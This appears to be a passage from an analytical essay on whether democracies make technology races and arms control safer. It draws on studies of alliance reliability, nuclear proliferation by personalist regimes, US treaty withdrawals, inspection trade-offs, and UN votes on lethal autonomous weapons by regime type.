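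Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser went further and questioned the evidence that democratic threats work better at all. The standard datasets contain few real attempts to coerce another state by threat, and whether the target responds with force is a poor measure of a threat's success. When Downes and Sechser used data on explicit demands backed by threats of force, democracies succeeded no more often than other states. Their criticism also weakens Weeks's figures, which rely on the same kind of data. Together, the two studies leave little support for a general democratic advantage, though personalist regimes may be at a disadvantage.

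All of this concerns threats in a crisis, when a leader's failure to act is hard to hide. Breaking a promise of restraint can be much easier to hide, so it matters more who would notice.

### Openness and the detection of cheating

There is little evidence that openness explains democracies' record on agreements, though the explanation is appealing. In the voter model, a partner or an international body reports the violation, and the domestic press only has to pass the report on. This works well for trade agreements because exporters notice when a foreign market closes to them, whatever kind of government closed it. But when a laboratory secretly resumes its work, there are no foreign customers to complain.

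Openness also makes compliance records hard to compare. Suppose two countries each break ten rules, and outsiders discover eight of the violations in the open country and three in the closed one. The open country will look far less reliable, even though the two behaved alike and its partners benefit from knowing about the violations. Counting complaints could therefore understate how well democracies comply compared with autocracies. It would also leave out the most important benefit of openness in a race, which is that rivals need not assume the worst.

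### What happens when leaders change

Leadership turnover might make a democracy's promises more credible to rivals, even though a new government could disown them. *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation* (McGillivray and Smith, 2005) presents a model in which foreign partners refuse to cooperate with a leader they have caught cheating for as long as that leader stays in office. Citizens can restore cooperation by removing the leader, and they do so if removal is easy enough. A democratic leader who expects this has a reason not to cheat.

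Evidence from alliances favours the view that democracies keep agreements more reliably. In *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009) studied alliances between two states from 1919 to 2001. They separated ordinary changes of leader from those in which the new leader drew support from different groups in society. A change of supporters was associated with ending alliances before their agreed date in non-democracies, but not in democracies.

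Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch had argued in 2004 that democracies may be less reliable allies. The two positions can both be partly right, because keeping an alliance in force is a weaker test of reliability than coming to an ally's aid. A government can leave a treaty in place for decades and still stay out of its ally's war. A state that has paused its research needs to know whether its partner will keep its promise when doing so becomes hard, and the treaty's survival is only partial evidence of that.

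Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, extended the comparison to other areas of foreign policy. When leaders with new supporters took office, democracies were steadier than non-democracies in their alliances, United Nations votes and use of economic sanctions. In trade, however, both kinds of government were more likely to change course. The evidence that democracies sign more agreements is strongest for trade, where they have not clearly been steadier than non-democracies.

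An agreement to slow down a commercial technology might resemble a trade agreement more than an alliance, because it would impose large losses on particular firms, and those firms could back a candidate who promised to end it. Democracies may also keep their alliances because they mostly join ones that all their main parties support. If so, an agreement that passed by a narrow margin would not be as stable.

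### Voters who reward a violation

Most of these theories assume that voters dislike it when their government breaks an agreement. Rickard (2010), in *Democratic differences*, points out that some voters gain from violations and may reward them. In March 2002, the United States imposed 30% tariffs on imported steel, which the WTO ruled illegal the following year. The George W. Bush administration had political reasons to risk such a ruling, since its party needed votes in steel-producing states such as Ohio and Pennsylvania.

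Whether such voters matter depends on the electoral system. An industry's 100 workers make up 10% of a district of 1,000 voters but only 0.1% of a district of 100,000. In majoritarian systems, where parties win power district by district, favours to a local industry can decide an election. Under proportional representation, seats depend on vote totals across the country or large districts, so parties gain more by pleasing broad groups such as consumers.

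Rickard counted formal complaints about illegal favours to particular industries, brought against democracies between 1980 and 2003 under the WTO and its predecessor agreement. Among well-established democracies, majoritarian countries had about four times as many expected violations as proportional ones, after accounting for wealth, exports and the size of the economy. The difference remained without the United States, which is involved in many disputes. The difference was smaller and less certain in a wider sample that included weaker democracies.

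Complaints are an imperfect measure of violations, because governments leave many unchallenged and may prefer to target large markets. But complainants win about 90% of WTO cases, so most complaints probably reflect a real violation. The comparison covers only democracies, so it can't show whether they comply more than autocracies. Rickard cites mixed results on that question. Beth Simmons, for example, found that among countries that joined the International Monetary Fund before 1980, democracies were more likely to violate their commitments.

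Rickard expects the pattern to extend to other agreements that help many people a little and hurt a few people a lot. Rickard suggests it may help explain why the United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. A safety agreement on technology would probably have similar effects. The United States and Britain both elect their legislatures by majoritarian rules, so an average for all democracies may overstate how dependable they are in this respect.

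### Cooperation where trade is heavy

Unlike the earlier test of trade agreements, *What Drives International Cooperation?* (Tarlea and Weiler, 2025) allows mixed pairs to differ freely from the others. It examines 1,567 documents that governments submitted in the WTO's Doha Round of trade talks between 2000 and 2012, and counts two governments as cooperating when both put their names to the same proposal or statement. It first estimates whether a pair cooperated at all in a given year, and then how often.

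Regime type and trade explained the pattern only in combination. Among countries that traded little with each other, autocratic pairs had about a 20% probability of cooperating and pairs with at least one democracy about 15%, a difference that could be due to chance. As trade rose, the probability increased to almost 80% for two democracies and almost 50% for mixed pairs. For autocratic pairs, trade made no clear difference.

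Tarlea and Weiler think lobbying explains this. Firms that sell abroad want their government to work with the countries that buy from them, and they find it easier to organise and reach officials in a democracy. On this account, democracy gives more influence to interests that are already strong, and does little to increase cooperation where nobody stands to gain much from it.

The finding for autocracies is less certain at high levels of trade, because few autocratic pairs trade that much. Nine in ten trade less than $150 million a year, while the equivalent threshold for democratic pairs is about $1.3 billion. Signing a joint proposal also falls far short of accepting a binding limit, and the Doha Round itself failed. Countries cooperated much less on agriculture and market access for industrial goods, where governments had most to lose, and democracies were not much more willing to compromise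 than other states. Those subjects resemble a technology race more closely than the easier ones that raise the average level of cooperation.

### Whether safety is a benefit voters can see

The voter model depends most on voters being able to see an agreement's benefit. Voters feel the effects of tariffs in the prices they pay, and a leader signs an agreement to avoid being blamed for a bad year. Voters have much less to go on when judging technological safety, because a year without a disaster looks the same whether the government was careful or lucky. If the chance that voters will blame a careful leader for an accident is only 1% in any term, *v* in the earlier example rises from 0.7 to 0.99, and a fully democratic leader's gain from an agreement falls from 7.3 to about 0.8. Even a modest political penalty for slowing down could outweigh that gain.

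The drawbacks of slowing down are easier to see than the benefits. Voters can read that a rival has taken the lead, and workers know when a project closes. Firms also have less reason to lobby for limits on a technology than for trade agreements, because exporters profit from an open market but few firms profit directly from preventing a disaster. Many of the firms that know the most about the technology would be the ones restricted.

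Audience costs and the threat of removing a cheating leader depend less on a visible benefit, but they still work only if voters mind the violation. Voters can learn of a violation through an accusation from abroad, but those who see the rival as an enemy may dismiss the accusation or admire their leader for getting ahead, much as some voters in steel states approved of an illegal tariff. Openness and legislative consent depend least on what the public notices. Inspectors can use good access even if no voter has heard of the agreement, and a few well-informed legislators can insist on safeguards.

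Climate policy is partly comparable because it also requires people to accept costs now to avoid damage that is spread out and partly in the future. Tarlea and Weiler cite work by Michèle Bättig and Thomas Bernauer, who found that democracies made stronger political commitments on climate change but did not clearly do more to cut emissions.

Fear can make people notice safety, so after a serious accident, or a public warning that people believe, a leader might win votes by joining an agreement and visibly keeping it. Governments could also add a benefit to the agreement that people would notice losing. A real version of the discovery-sharing pact in *The IAEA Solution*, for example, might include medical advances or access to a market. Exporters and patients would then have a reason to object if their government cheated. Senior officials in a single-party state might also have a reason to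 object, if they valued the same benefits and could remove their leader.

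## The record on nuclear, biological and other weapons

Trade deals and alliances only roughly indicate how a government handles a dangerous technology. Testing premise 3 of the hopeful argument requires evidence from such technologies themselves, and the largest body of it concerns nuclear weapons. For years, most researchers found that regime type made little difference to which states sought them. In 2004, Sonali Singh and Christopher Way found no clear effect of democracy, and in 2007, Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke found a negligible one. In 2009, Matthew Kroenig found that democracy was associated with more nuclear proliferation.

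### Who sought the bomb

In *Making It Personal*, Way and Weeks (2014) argued that earlier researchers had compared the wrong groups. Grouping all autocracies together hides the difference between personalist regimes and the rest. Suppose that personalist regimes seek the bomb in 6% of years, other autocracies in 1.5%, and democracies in 2.5%. If a third of autocracies are personalist, the average for all autocracies is 3%, so comparing them with democracies would show little difference.

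The data in Way and Weeks's 2012 draft cover 1946 to 2009, with one observation for each country in each year, and a country drops out once it has the bomb. For most of the period, Way and Weeks identified personalist regimes with eight questions, such as whether the leader personally controls the security forces and whether high office depends on the leader's favour. Stalin and Mao count as personalist rulers, but Khrushchev does not. Because researchers disagree about when some programmes began, Way and Weeks used two sets of dates.

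| | Singh and Way's dates | Jo and Gartzke's dates |
|---|---|---|
| Share of years personalist regimes sought the bomb | 7.0% | 5.4% |
| Share of years all other regimes did | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| Odds for personalist regimes, as a multiple of others' | 4.95 | 6.11 |

The odds in the last row account for land borders, military and industrial capability, and income, and exclude countries with very small economies. If other regimes seek nuclear weapons in 2.1% of years, odds 4.95 times as high mean a chance of about 9.6% a year.

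Way and Weeks left past conflicts out of their main models. Personalist rulers get into more conflicts, and conflict may lead a country to want nuclear weapons, so holding conflict constant would remove part of the effect they wanted to measure. The result held when they added rivalries and military disputes, and when they dropped North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya one at a time.

The effect is smaller for starting a programme than for having one. By Singh and Way's dates, Libya sought the bomb from 1970 to 2003 and never got it, so one failed programme accounts for more than 30 observations of a country having a programme. When Way and Weeks looked only at starts, personalist regimes were about two and a half times as likely as others to begin a programme in a given year. But there were only 15 to 17 starts, and in some versions of the analysis the result is not statistically significant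 at the usual 5% level.

Way and Weeks attribute the pattern to these rulers' fears. A strong army can remove a dictator, so Saddam Hussein restricted contact even between senior Iraqi officers, which left the army bad at fighting. A nuclear programme helps protect a ruler from foreign powers and gives the new military capacity to scientists, who are unlikely to stage a coup. A personalist ruler also has few colleagues who can object to the expense. North Korea spent heavily on its programme in the 1990s while many of its people starved.

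These findings compare personalist regimes with all others, so they do not show that democracies are more restrained than autocracies run by a party or a group of officers. As with the credibility of threats, the clearest difference depends on whether anyone can stop the ruler.

Some separate evidence favours democracies. Way and Weeks cite research by Nicholas Miller and Scott Sagan, who found that democracies' commitments were more durable once they had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The finding covers only whether states keep a commitment they have made, and several democracies had built nuclear weapons before the treaty existed.

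### The democracies that built it

Way and Weeks's data on which states sought nuclear weapons leave out the United States, because it had already tested one by July 1945. The comparison therefore omits the decision to build the first bomb, which was made by a democracy. Of the ten states that have built nuclear weapons, five were democracies at the time: the United States, Britain, France, India and Israel, which has never confirmed having them. Pakistan tested its weapons under an elected government in 1998, but its army had great influence over the programme.

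The United States began its atomic bomb project out of fear that Germany would build a bomb first. In late 1944, Allied investigators found documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near building one. The American project continued, and only one of its scientists, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left on grounds of conscience after learning that the Germans had given up. The first test took place two months after Germany surrendered. The United States still had other reasons to continue, since it was at war with Japan. But it no longer had a rival in the race to build a bomb, and neither Congress nor the voters could respond to that change because hardly any of them knew about the project.

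Britain's decision to build an atomic bomb is a partial counterexample to the claim that democracies trust each other. American and British scientists had worked on the wartime bomb together, but in 1946 Congress passed a law that cut Britain off from nuclear information. Later that year Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, told colleagues that Britain had to have its own bomb, in part because he resented how his American counterpart had just spoken to him. The Soviet threat also mattered, but Britain wanted the bomb partly to keep its standing with a democratic ally.

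Later events support the hopeful argument better. The United States did not treat the British bomb as a danger, and in 1958 the two countries agreed to resume sharing nuclear weapons technology. In the race models' terms, enmity between them was low, though a common enemy may explain that just as well as shared democracy does.

Voters have pushed both for and against nuclear weapons. Sweden worked towards a bomb in the 1950s and gave up in the 1960s after a long public debate, and some historians credit mass campaigns with restraining programmes elsewhere in Europe and in Japan. But Way and Weeks note that nuclear weapons have often been popular in France, India and Pakistan. *Navigating the New Nuclear Map*, an introduction to a set of essays in the *Texas National Security Review*, describes persistent public support in South Korea and Poland for acquiring nuclear weapons or sharing an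 ally's.

A 2023 survey of 27,250 people in 24 countries, summarised by the Belfer Center at Harvard, found that many people both support nuclear arsenals as a deterrent and want to eliminate nuclear weapons. A government that followed public opinion could therefore justify either building more weapons or negotiating to eliminate them.

### Who supports arms control

States that already have a weapon, or never wanted it, can still differ over arms control, meaning agreed limits on developing, holding, trading or using weapons. In *External Threats, Internal Threats, and State Support for Arms Control* (2022), the political scientist Tobias Risse measured states' positions from their votes in the United Nations General Assembly. A yes vote does not always mean support for arms control, since some resolutions would weaken it and others are mainly about another dispute. Risse therefore coded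 1,178 post-Cold War resolutions by hand, judging whether each one strengthened or weakened arms control and whether something else might be driving the votes. He then gave every vote a value.

Risse's *Democracy and State Support for Arms Control* (2025) also relies on UN votes. According to the Peace Research Center Prague, it is the first global quantitative study of how a state's level of liberal democracy relates to its support for arms control. Democracies back limits on conventional weapons, such as guns, mines and tanks, whoever proposes them, but they back nuclear limits only when democracies lead the effort.

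Individual votes can go against the general tendency. In October 2025, Egypt, an autocracy, proposed a zone free of nuclear weapons in the Middle East. The UN General Assembly's disarmament committee approved the proposal by 171 votes to 3, with Australia, Austria and Belgium among those in favour, according to United Nations records. That autumn, the full Assembly also passed a resolution on guarantees that nuclear powers would not use their weapons against states without them. The vote was 120 to none, with 60 abstentions, according to the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. In past years, most of the states abstaining on this resolution have been the United States and its allies.

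Those two votes suggest an explanation other than distrust of autocracies. Autocracies and non-aligned states may propose more of the measures that American allies dislike. Australia and Belgium give up nothing if the Middle East has no nuclear weapons, but they rely on American nuclear weapons for their own defence, so a limit on how the United States may use them could weaken that defence. *Antinomies of Democratic Arms Control in the 1990s*, a project of the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF), similarly found that NATO membership made states without nuclear weapons more reserved about nuclear disarmament. It also found that a state's power was related to its nuclear policy but not to its policy on other weapons. The project concluded that democracy was only a background factor.

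If Risse's finding does reflect distrust, a democracy racing an autocracy would be wary of even reasonable proposals from the other side, making agreement harder to reach. Democracies' broader support for limits on conventional weapons offers little reassurance, because a technology that could give one side dominance is more like nuclear weapons than landmines.

Treaty membership is consistent with the part of the finding about conventional weapons. In 2021, the United States invited about 110 governments to a Summit for Democracy. The Forum on the Arms Trade, a network of experts, calculated how many of them had joined each of three treaties by May 2022. The last column gives a rough estimate for the remaining countries, based on each treaty's total membership at the time.

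| Treaty | Summit invitees | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Mine Ban Treaty | 89% | about 75% |
| Arms Trade Treaty | 75% | about 33% |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | 63% | about 47% |

The guest list was only a rough guide to which countries were democracies, since it included Angola and Pakistan. The United States was not a party to any of the three treaties, and 46% of its major arms deliveries from 2012 to 2021 went to countries it did not invite.

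Risse (2024), in *External threats and state support for arms control*, found that disputes and rivalries had no significant effect on states' support for arms control. Either threats do not matter, or two effects cancel out, because a treaty stops a threatened state from arming but also stops its rival. In later work, summarised in the Peace Research Center Prague's *New research on interstate rivalry and state support for arms control*, Risse found that weaker states facing a major power are an exception. Their support falls because the major power can shape the rules to bind the weaker state more than itself. Rivalry between two major powers makes little difference to either one's support.

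That last result is mildly encouraging for a race between the United States and China, because it suggests that rivalry alone need not rule out agreement. But a vote on a resolution commits a country to very little, and when more is at stake, a threat can drive countries out of an agreement. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all gave notice that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. All five are democracies that border Russia, which never joined the treaty.

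### Keeping, cheating and leaving

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was an early agreement that stopped a race in an expensive technology. Before it, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building larger and larger battleships. The treaty capped the total size of each battle fleet at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The five countries scrapped ships and, with a few exceptions, stopped building new battleships for a decade.

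Shared democracy can't explain why the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 held, because its members had different systems of government. Mussolini took power in Italy eight months after the signing. Japan had elections and party governments, but its army and navy answered to the emperor. It helped that nobody can hide a battleship for long. Competition continued where the treaty's limits were loose. The treaty restricted the size of each cruiser but not the number, so the navies built more cruisers.

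The way the treaty ended fits the democratic theory better. Many Japanese naval officers hated the lower limit. In 1932, a group of them murdered the prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi, and party government ended. Japan gave the required two years' notice to withdraw in December 1934. The civilians who had accepted the limits had lost control of the navy, and that mattered more than any change in the treaty's terms.

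The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but included no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its secret weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to do civilian research. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1992, Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the military had caused the outbreak.

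The United States, by contrast, gave up offensive biological weapons in 1969 under President Nixon, before there was a treaty. The openness of American society probably helped. The year before, thousands of sheep had died near an army test site in Utah after a nerve agent test, and newspapers and members of Congress had demanded answers about chemical and biological weapons. But this openness did not convince the Soviet side. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later recalled that he and his colleagues did not believe the American programme had ended. They thought they were still in a race ten years after the United States had dropped out, when an accident of the kind that makes races dangerous killed people in Sverdlovsk.

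American democracy has a worse record on staying in treaties. Leaving aside regional treaties and agreements that never went to the Senate, the United States made 24 major decisions on arms control treaties between 1963 and 2021. It supported the treaty in 15 of them. These are the other nine:

| Year | Treaty | What happened | President |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | SALT II, on long-range nuclear weapons | Ratification stopped | Carter |
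| 1997 | Mine Ban Treaty | Refusal to sign | Clinton |
| 1999 | Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | Defeat in the Senate | Clinton |
| 2001 | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Withdrawal | G. W. Bush |
| 2008 | Convention on Cluster Munitions | Refusal to sign | G. W. Bush |
| 2017 | Ban on nuclear weapons | Refusal to sign | Trump |
| 2018 | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | Withdrawal | Trump |
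| 2019 | Arms Trade Treaty | Signature withdrawn | Trump |
| 2020 | Open Skies Treaty, on observation flights | Withdrawal | Trump |

Eight of the nine cases came after the Cold War, and most of them fit one of two patterns. Under Democratic presidents, treaties failed when they seemed one-sided, for example because Russia and China were not going to join. Republican presidents refused or left treaties when conservatives were strong in the Senate. The 2001 withdrawal fits neither pattern. A year later, in much the same circumstances, the same president signed a new nuclear treaty with Russia, although it had few binding limits and no inspections. There are too few cases to use these patterns for prediction.

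The INF Treaty shows how much can depend on one election. In 2014, the Obama administration publicly accused Russia of breaking the treaty but stayed in it to press Russia to comply. The Trump administration made the same accusation and withdrew. American arms control commitments look less steady than democracies' alliances, probably because Democrats and Republicans agree less about arms control than about NATO.

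American rules also make it easier to leave a treaty than to join one. Joining requires the approval of two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 out of 100 can block it. The constitution does not specify who may end a treaty, and presidents have done it alone. Requiring legislative consent makes an agreement harder to reach, as the theory predicts, but does much less to protect it afterwards.

Winning that consent can also require more spending on weapons. Obama needed Republican votes for New START, a 2010 treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, and promised 85 billion dollars to modernise the nuclear arsenal. Thirteen Republicans voted in favour. *Ratification Premium* describes such deals as a way for leaders with a reputation for being soft on defence to win over respected experts in Congress, who then assure their colleagues that a treaty is safe.

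New START expired in February 2026. A commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, calls it the last binding nuclear arms control agreement between the United States and Russia. In autumn 2025, Russia had offered to keep to the treaty's main limits, and President Trump had said this "sounds like a good idea". The United States had not formally answered by mid-October, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN First Committee Gathers as New START Expiry Looms* (2025). In *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, by Arbatova, Perkovich and van Hooft, George Perkovich blames the collapse of nuclear arms control on domestic politics that punish compromise, as well as on new technologies and the growing number of competitors.

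An open withdrawal from a treaty is less dangerous to a rival than secret cheating. The United States gave notice each time it left a treaty, so other governments could prepare, whereas nobody could respond to the Soviet Biopreparat program until defectors described it. But states also have less reason to join a treaty that might end with the next election. A state may refuse to destroy a capability that would take ten years to rebuild if it trusts the other side's promise for only four years.

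### Casualties and the appeal of new weapons

Treaty votes show how democracies treat existing weapons. Some researchers think democracy also creates demand for new ones. Niklas Schörnig and colleagues in Frankfurt argue that this demand comes from concern about casualties, which is why democracies in particular favour high technology.

*Killer Drones* (Sauer and Schörnig, 2012) argues that democracies keep investing in weapons that put more distance between their soldiers and the enemy. Voters dislike seeing their own soldiers die, and leaders who need votes try to avoid it. Precision missiles and drones let a government use force at less risk to its troops, and they are also expected to kill fewer civilians, which matters to many voters. Rivals see a state that can attack without losing much support at home, and they arm in response. Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without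 a human decision, would take this trend further.

This might also affect decisions about war, as an invented example shows. Suppose an operation would gain a leader 10 points of public support, but each soldier's death would lose 0.1 points. If the leader expects 200 deaths, the loss would be 20 points, and the operation does not happen. If drones reduce the expected deaths to 20, the loss would be only 2 points, and the operation becomes attractive. The public's aversion to casualties, which had restrained the leader, is also a reason to fund the drones that remove this restraint.

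NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo lasted 78 days without an allied combat death, the kind of war that casualty-averse democracies would be expected to prefer. But autocracies want precision weapons too. Russia has accepted enormous casualties in Ukraine and still produces huge numbers of drones because they are effective. Casualty aversion may explain why democracies pursued precision weapons early and spent so much on them, but a world of autocracies would probably have pursued them too.

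The argument fits surprisingly well with democracies' support for conventional arms control. A rich democracy with guided missiles can give up landmines without losing much military strength, and doing so pleases voters who are horrified by what mines do to civilians. So its support for banning old weapons is weak evidence about whether it would give up a new weapon that it leads in developing.

### Secrecy inside a democracy

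Most of the ways democracy might make a race safer depend on someone outside the government finding out what it is doing. Nuclear weapons are the best test of whether democratic control survives when a government considers secrecy essential, and democratic control of them has been poor.

The wartime American atomic bomb project employed more than 100,000 people and cost about two billion dollars. Congress supplied the money, but only a few of its leaders knew what it was for. Harry Truman, the vice president, learned the full story only after he became president in April 1945. In Britain, a small group of ministers decided to build the bomb in January 1947 without telling the rest of the cabinet. Parliament heard of it 16 months later, in a brief reply to a question. When Winston Churchill returned to office in 1951, he was surprised that the previous government had spent nearly 100 million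 pounds on the project without Parliament noticing.

*The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* examines whether any democratic process could control nuclear decisions. It describes nuclear-armed democracies as "restricted" because democratic processes cannot control one part of what the state does. Some limits are hard to avoid, since a long-range missile arrives in about half an hour, too soon to debate a response. The Loop's *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons* argues that many others are avoidable political decisions about deterrence. France, for example, carried out 193 nuclear tests in French Polynesia between 1966 and 1996 and kept many of the fallout records secret for decades from the citizens who lived there, although publishing them sooner would not have weakened its deterrent much.

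This distinction is fairly hopeful for technology races. Development takes years, so a legislature has time to hold hearings and an independent body has time to check safety. Britain's Parliament could have debated the bomb in 1947 without slowing the response to any attack. But a government in a race has a ready reason to refuse such scrutiny, since anything it tells the public also reaches its rival. That reason grows stronger as the race gets closer, and the government becomes less like the open state the hopeful argument relies on.

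Openness does not guarantee restraint either, because a public that can hold its government to account may approve of the government's choices. Americans have known about their nuclear arsenal since August 1945, and for most of the Cold War they voted for governments that enlarged or modernised it.

### Inspection that reveals too much

The need for secrecy can also prevent arms agreements between states. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020) asked why states spend so much on arming when they could agree to spend less and keep the same balance of power. They argue that an agreement needs enough inspection to show that neither side is cheating, but that this inspection also reveals what weapons each state has, where it keeps them and how well they are protected. If a rival could use that knowledge to attack or gain an advantage, the state is safer refusing the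 agreement, even if it intends to comply.

Coe and Vaynman traced this problem in three arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries: Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War of 1991, competition among the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. In the starkest case, Iraq destroyed most of its banned weapons in 1991 but kept obstructing the inspectors who could have confirmed it. Saddam Hussein did not want Iran to learn how weak Iraq was, or the United States to learn how his security services worked. The second fear was reasonable, because American intelligence did use the inspections to spy on those services.

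The trade-off also helps explain which agreements succeed. The first limits on American and Soviet missiles, in 1972, applied mainly to launchers that satellites could count. Neither side had to let inspectors in, so checking compliance revealed little that the other side did not already know. Battleships had suited the Washington treaty for a similar reason.

Open societies might ease the problem, because inspectors would reveal less that is new. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rival must know 60% of the facts about a programme to rule out cheating. If newspapers, public budgets and parliamentary hearings already reveal 40%, inspectors need to find only another 20 percentage points. In a closed state where the rival knows only 5%, they need to find another 55. Two open states could therefore reach an agreement that two closed ones would refuse. An agreement between an open and a closed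 state would still need the consent of the closed one, which would have to reveal more.

In 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's aircraft photograph their territory. Khrushchev dismissed the plan as spying. Even if the American offer was sincere, the Soviet Union had more to lose. It could already learn a great deal about American bases from maps and the press, and the plan would have taken away the advantage of its own secrecy.

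A closed state that has refused inspections can later accept them, though. In the INF Treaty of 1987, the Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev accepted inspectors at its missile sites, and it and the United States destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. The Soviet Union was loosening its controls at home by then, but it was not a democracy. During the talks, the United States had demanded the right to inspect almost anywhere. American officials narrowed the demand once Soviet negotiators seemed ready to agree, because they did not want Soviet inspectors in secret American facilities and private factories.

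The main nuclear arms control agreements of the Cold War were all between a democracy and an autocracy. Britain, France and the United States never signed a treaty limiting the missiles they could aim at one another, because they did not fear one another enough to need one. Shared democracy may therefore do more to make arms control unnecessary than to make it easier. This is some help if all the leading competitors are democracies, but very little if any of them is not.

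The technology, as well as the regime, affects how much inspectors need to see. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argued in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that arms control is hardest when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and it is used throughout the economy. Checking for violations then requires intrusive inspections, which expose many unrelated secrets. Biology comes close to this description because a vaccine laboratory has much of the equipment needed to make weapons. In 2001, after more than six years of negotiations, the United States rejected a plan to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The Bush administration argued that inspections would put defence research and companies' trade secrets at risk and would still miss determined cheats.

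## Votes and agreements on AI by type of government

Governments have now voted on, signed or refused enough texts about AI for a first test of premise 4, that the supposed benefits of democracy carry over to AI. If the single-state claim is right, democracies should support limits on AI more often than autocracies do. If the pair claim is right, two democracies should agree with each other more readily than other pairs of states do.

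United Nations votes are useful for comparing types of government because nearly every state votes on the same text. AI has also become a major subject at the UN. Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026) reports that 128 delegations raised it in the general debate of September 2026, compared with five in 2022.

### The votes on autonomous weapons

The UN General Assembly has voted on a resolution about autonomous weapons every year since 2023. In the official roll call for December 2024 (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2024), 166 states voted yes, 3 voted no and 15 abstained. The three opponents were Belarus, North Korea and Russia, all autocracies. That fits the theory, but they are only three votes, and the abstentions were more mixed. Seven came from democracies (Estonia, Fiji, Israel, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania) and eight from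 autocracies (China, India, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye and Ukraine).

A year later the vote was 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the countries that voted no or abstained. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted no again, joined by Burundi, Israel and the United States. Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye abstained.

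Of the 193 UN members that could have voted, V-Dem's 2025 classification counts 85 as democracies and 87 as autocracies. It leaves out the other 21, which are small states such as Monaco and Tonga. The table uses the 2025 classification for both years, so any change comes from the votes and not from countries changing category. Percentages are shares of the votes each group cast, counting abstentions as votes.

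| Year | Group | Yes | No | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Democracies | 77 (92%) | 0 (0%) | 7 (8%) |
| 2024 | Autocracies | 70 (86%) | 3 (4%) | 8 (10%) |
| 2025 | Democracies | 65 to 81 (94–95%) | 2 (2–3%) | 2 (2–3%) |
| 2025 | Autocracies | 62 to 78 (87–90%) | 4 (5–6%) | 5 (6–7%) |

The 2025 figures are ranges because 16 members did not vote, and the ranges cover every way of dividing those 16 between the groups. How they are divided hardly changes the percentages.

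The great majority of autocracies voted for the resolution, though democracies supported it slightly more often, by about 5 percentage points in 2024 and by 4 to 8 points in 2025. The difference depends on some debatable classifications. If India counts as a democracy, as it does in the EIU's index, the 2024 gap shrinks to about 3 points.

The same roll call allows a rough test of the pair claim. The test is how likely two states, chosen at random from those that voted in 2024, were to have voted the same way.

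| Pair | Chance of the same vote |
|---|---|
| Two democracies | 85% |
| One democracy, one autocracy | 80% |
| Two autocracies | 75% |

Democratic pairs came first and autocratic pairs last, as with trade agreements. But the figure for mixed pairs is exactly halfway between the other two, as we would expect if each democracy was a little more likely to vote yes, whoever else was voting. There is no sign that democracies agreed with each other in particular, or that mixed pairs had any special difficulty agreeing.

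The trend also gives the theory little support. In the first vote, in December 2023, only Belarus, India, Mali and Russia voted against, as Human Rights Watch (2024) reported, and Israel was the only democracy among the 11 states that abstained. The number of democracies withholding support was therefore one in 2023, seven in 2024 and four in 2025. The four in 2025 included the United States, which matters more to an AI race than most of the others combined.

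In autumn 2026 the resolution returned to the Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee, which votes before the full Assembly does. It received 163 votes in favour, according to *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* by Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign for a treaty. The committee's 2025 vote was 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions.

### What a yes vote commits a state to

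The UN General Assembly's resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) encourages states to hold further discussions and puts the subject on the next year's agenda. Its most demanding paragraph calls on members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty forum in Geneva, to work towards finishing a draft "with a view to future negotiations". The resolution does not ban any weapons or set a date.

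Support fell a little where the text came closer to a treaty. Reaching Critical Will recorded the separate votes that states held on some paragraphs. No state opposed the paragraph affirming that international law applies to autonomous weapons, and 9 abstained. On the paragraph about future negotiations, 5 states voted no and 14 abstained.

A government can also vote for a resolution after working to weaken it. The United States voted for the 2024 resolution, but according to Human Rights Watch (2024), the text left out a mandate for treaty negotiations because a few states, "notably the United States", had strongly opposed one. Britain has also voted yes while maintaining that existing law is enough. The 92% support among democracies in 2024 therefore overstates how many of them wanted binding limits.

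Sponsoring a resolution takes more effort than voting for one, and regime type makes more difference to which states do it. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) lists Austria and 30 co-sponsors of the 2025 text. V-Dem rates 26 of these 31 states individually, and about 20 of the 26 are democracies. Nearly a quarter of all democracies in the UN therefore sponsored the text, compared with about 7% of autocracies. A few sponsors, such as Armenia and the Philippines, are close to the line between democracy and autocracy, but reclassifying them would not remove the gap. The autocratic sponsors included Cuba, Kazakhstan and Venezuela.

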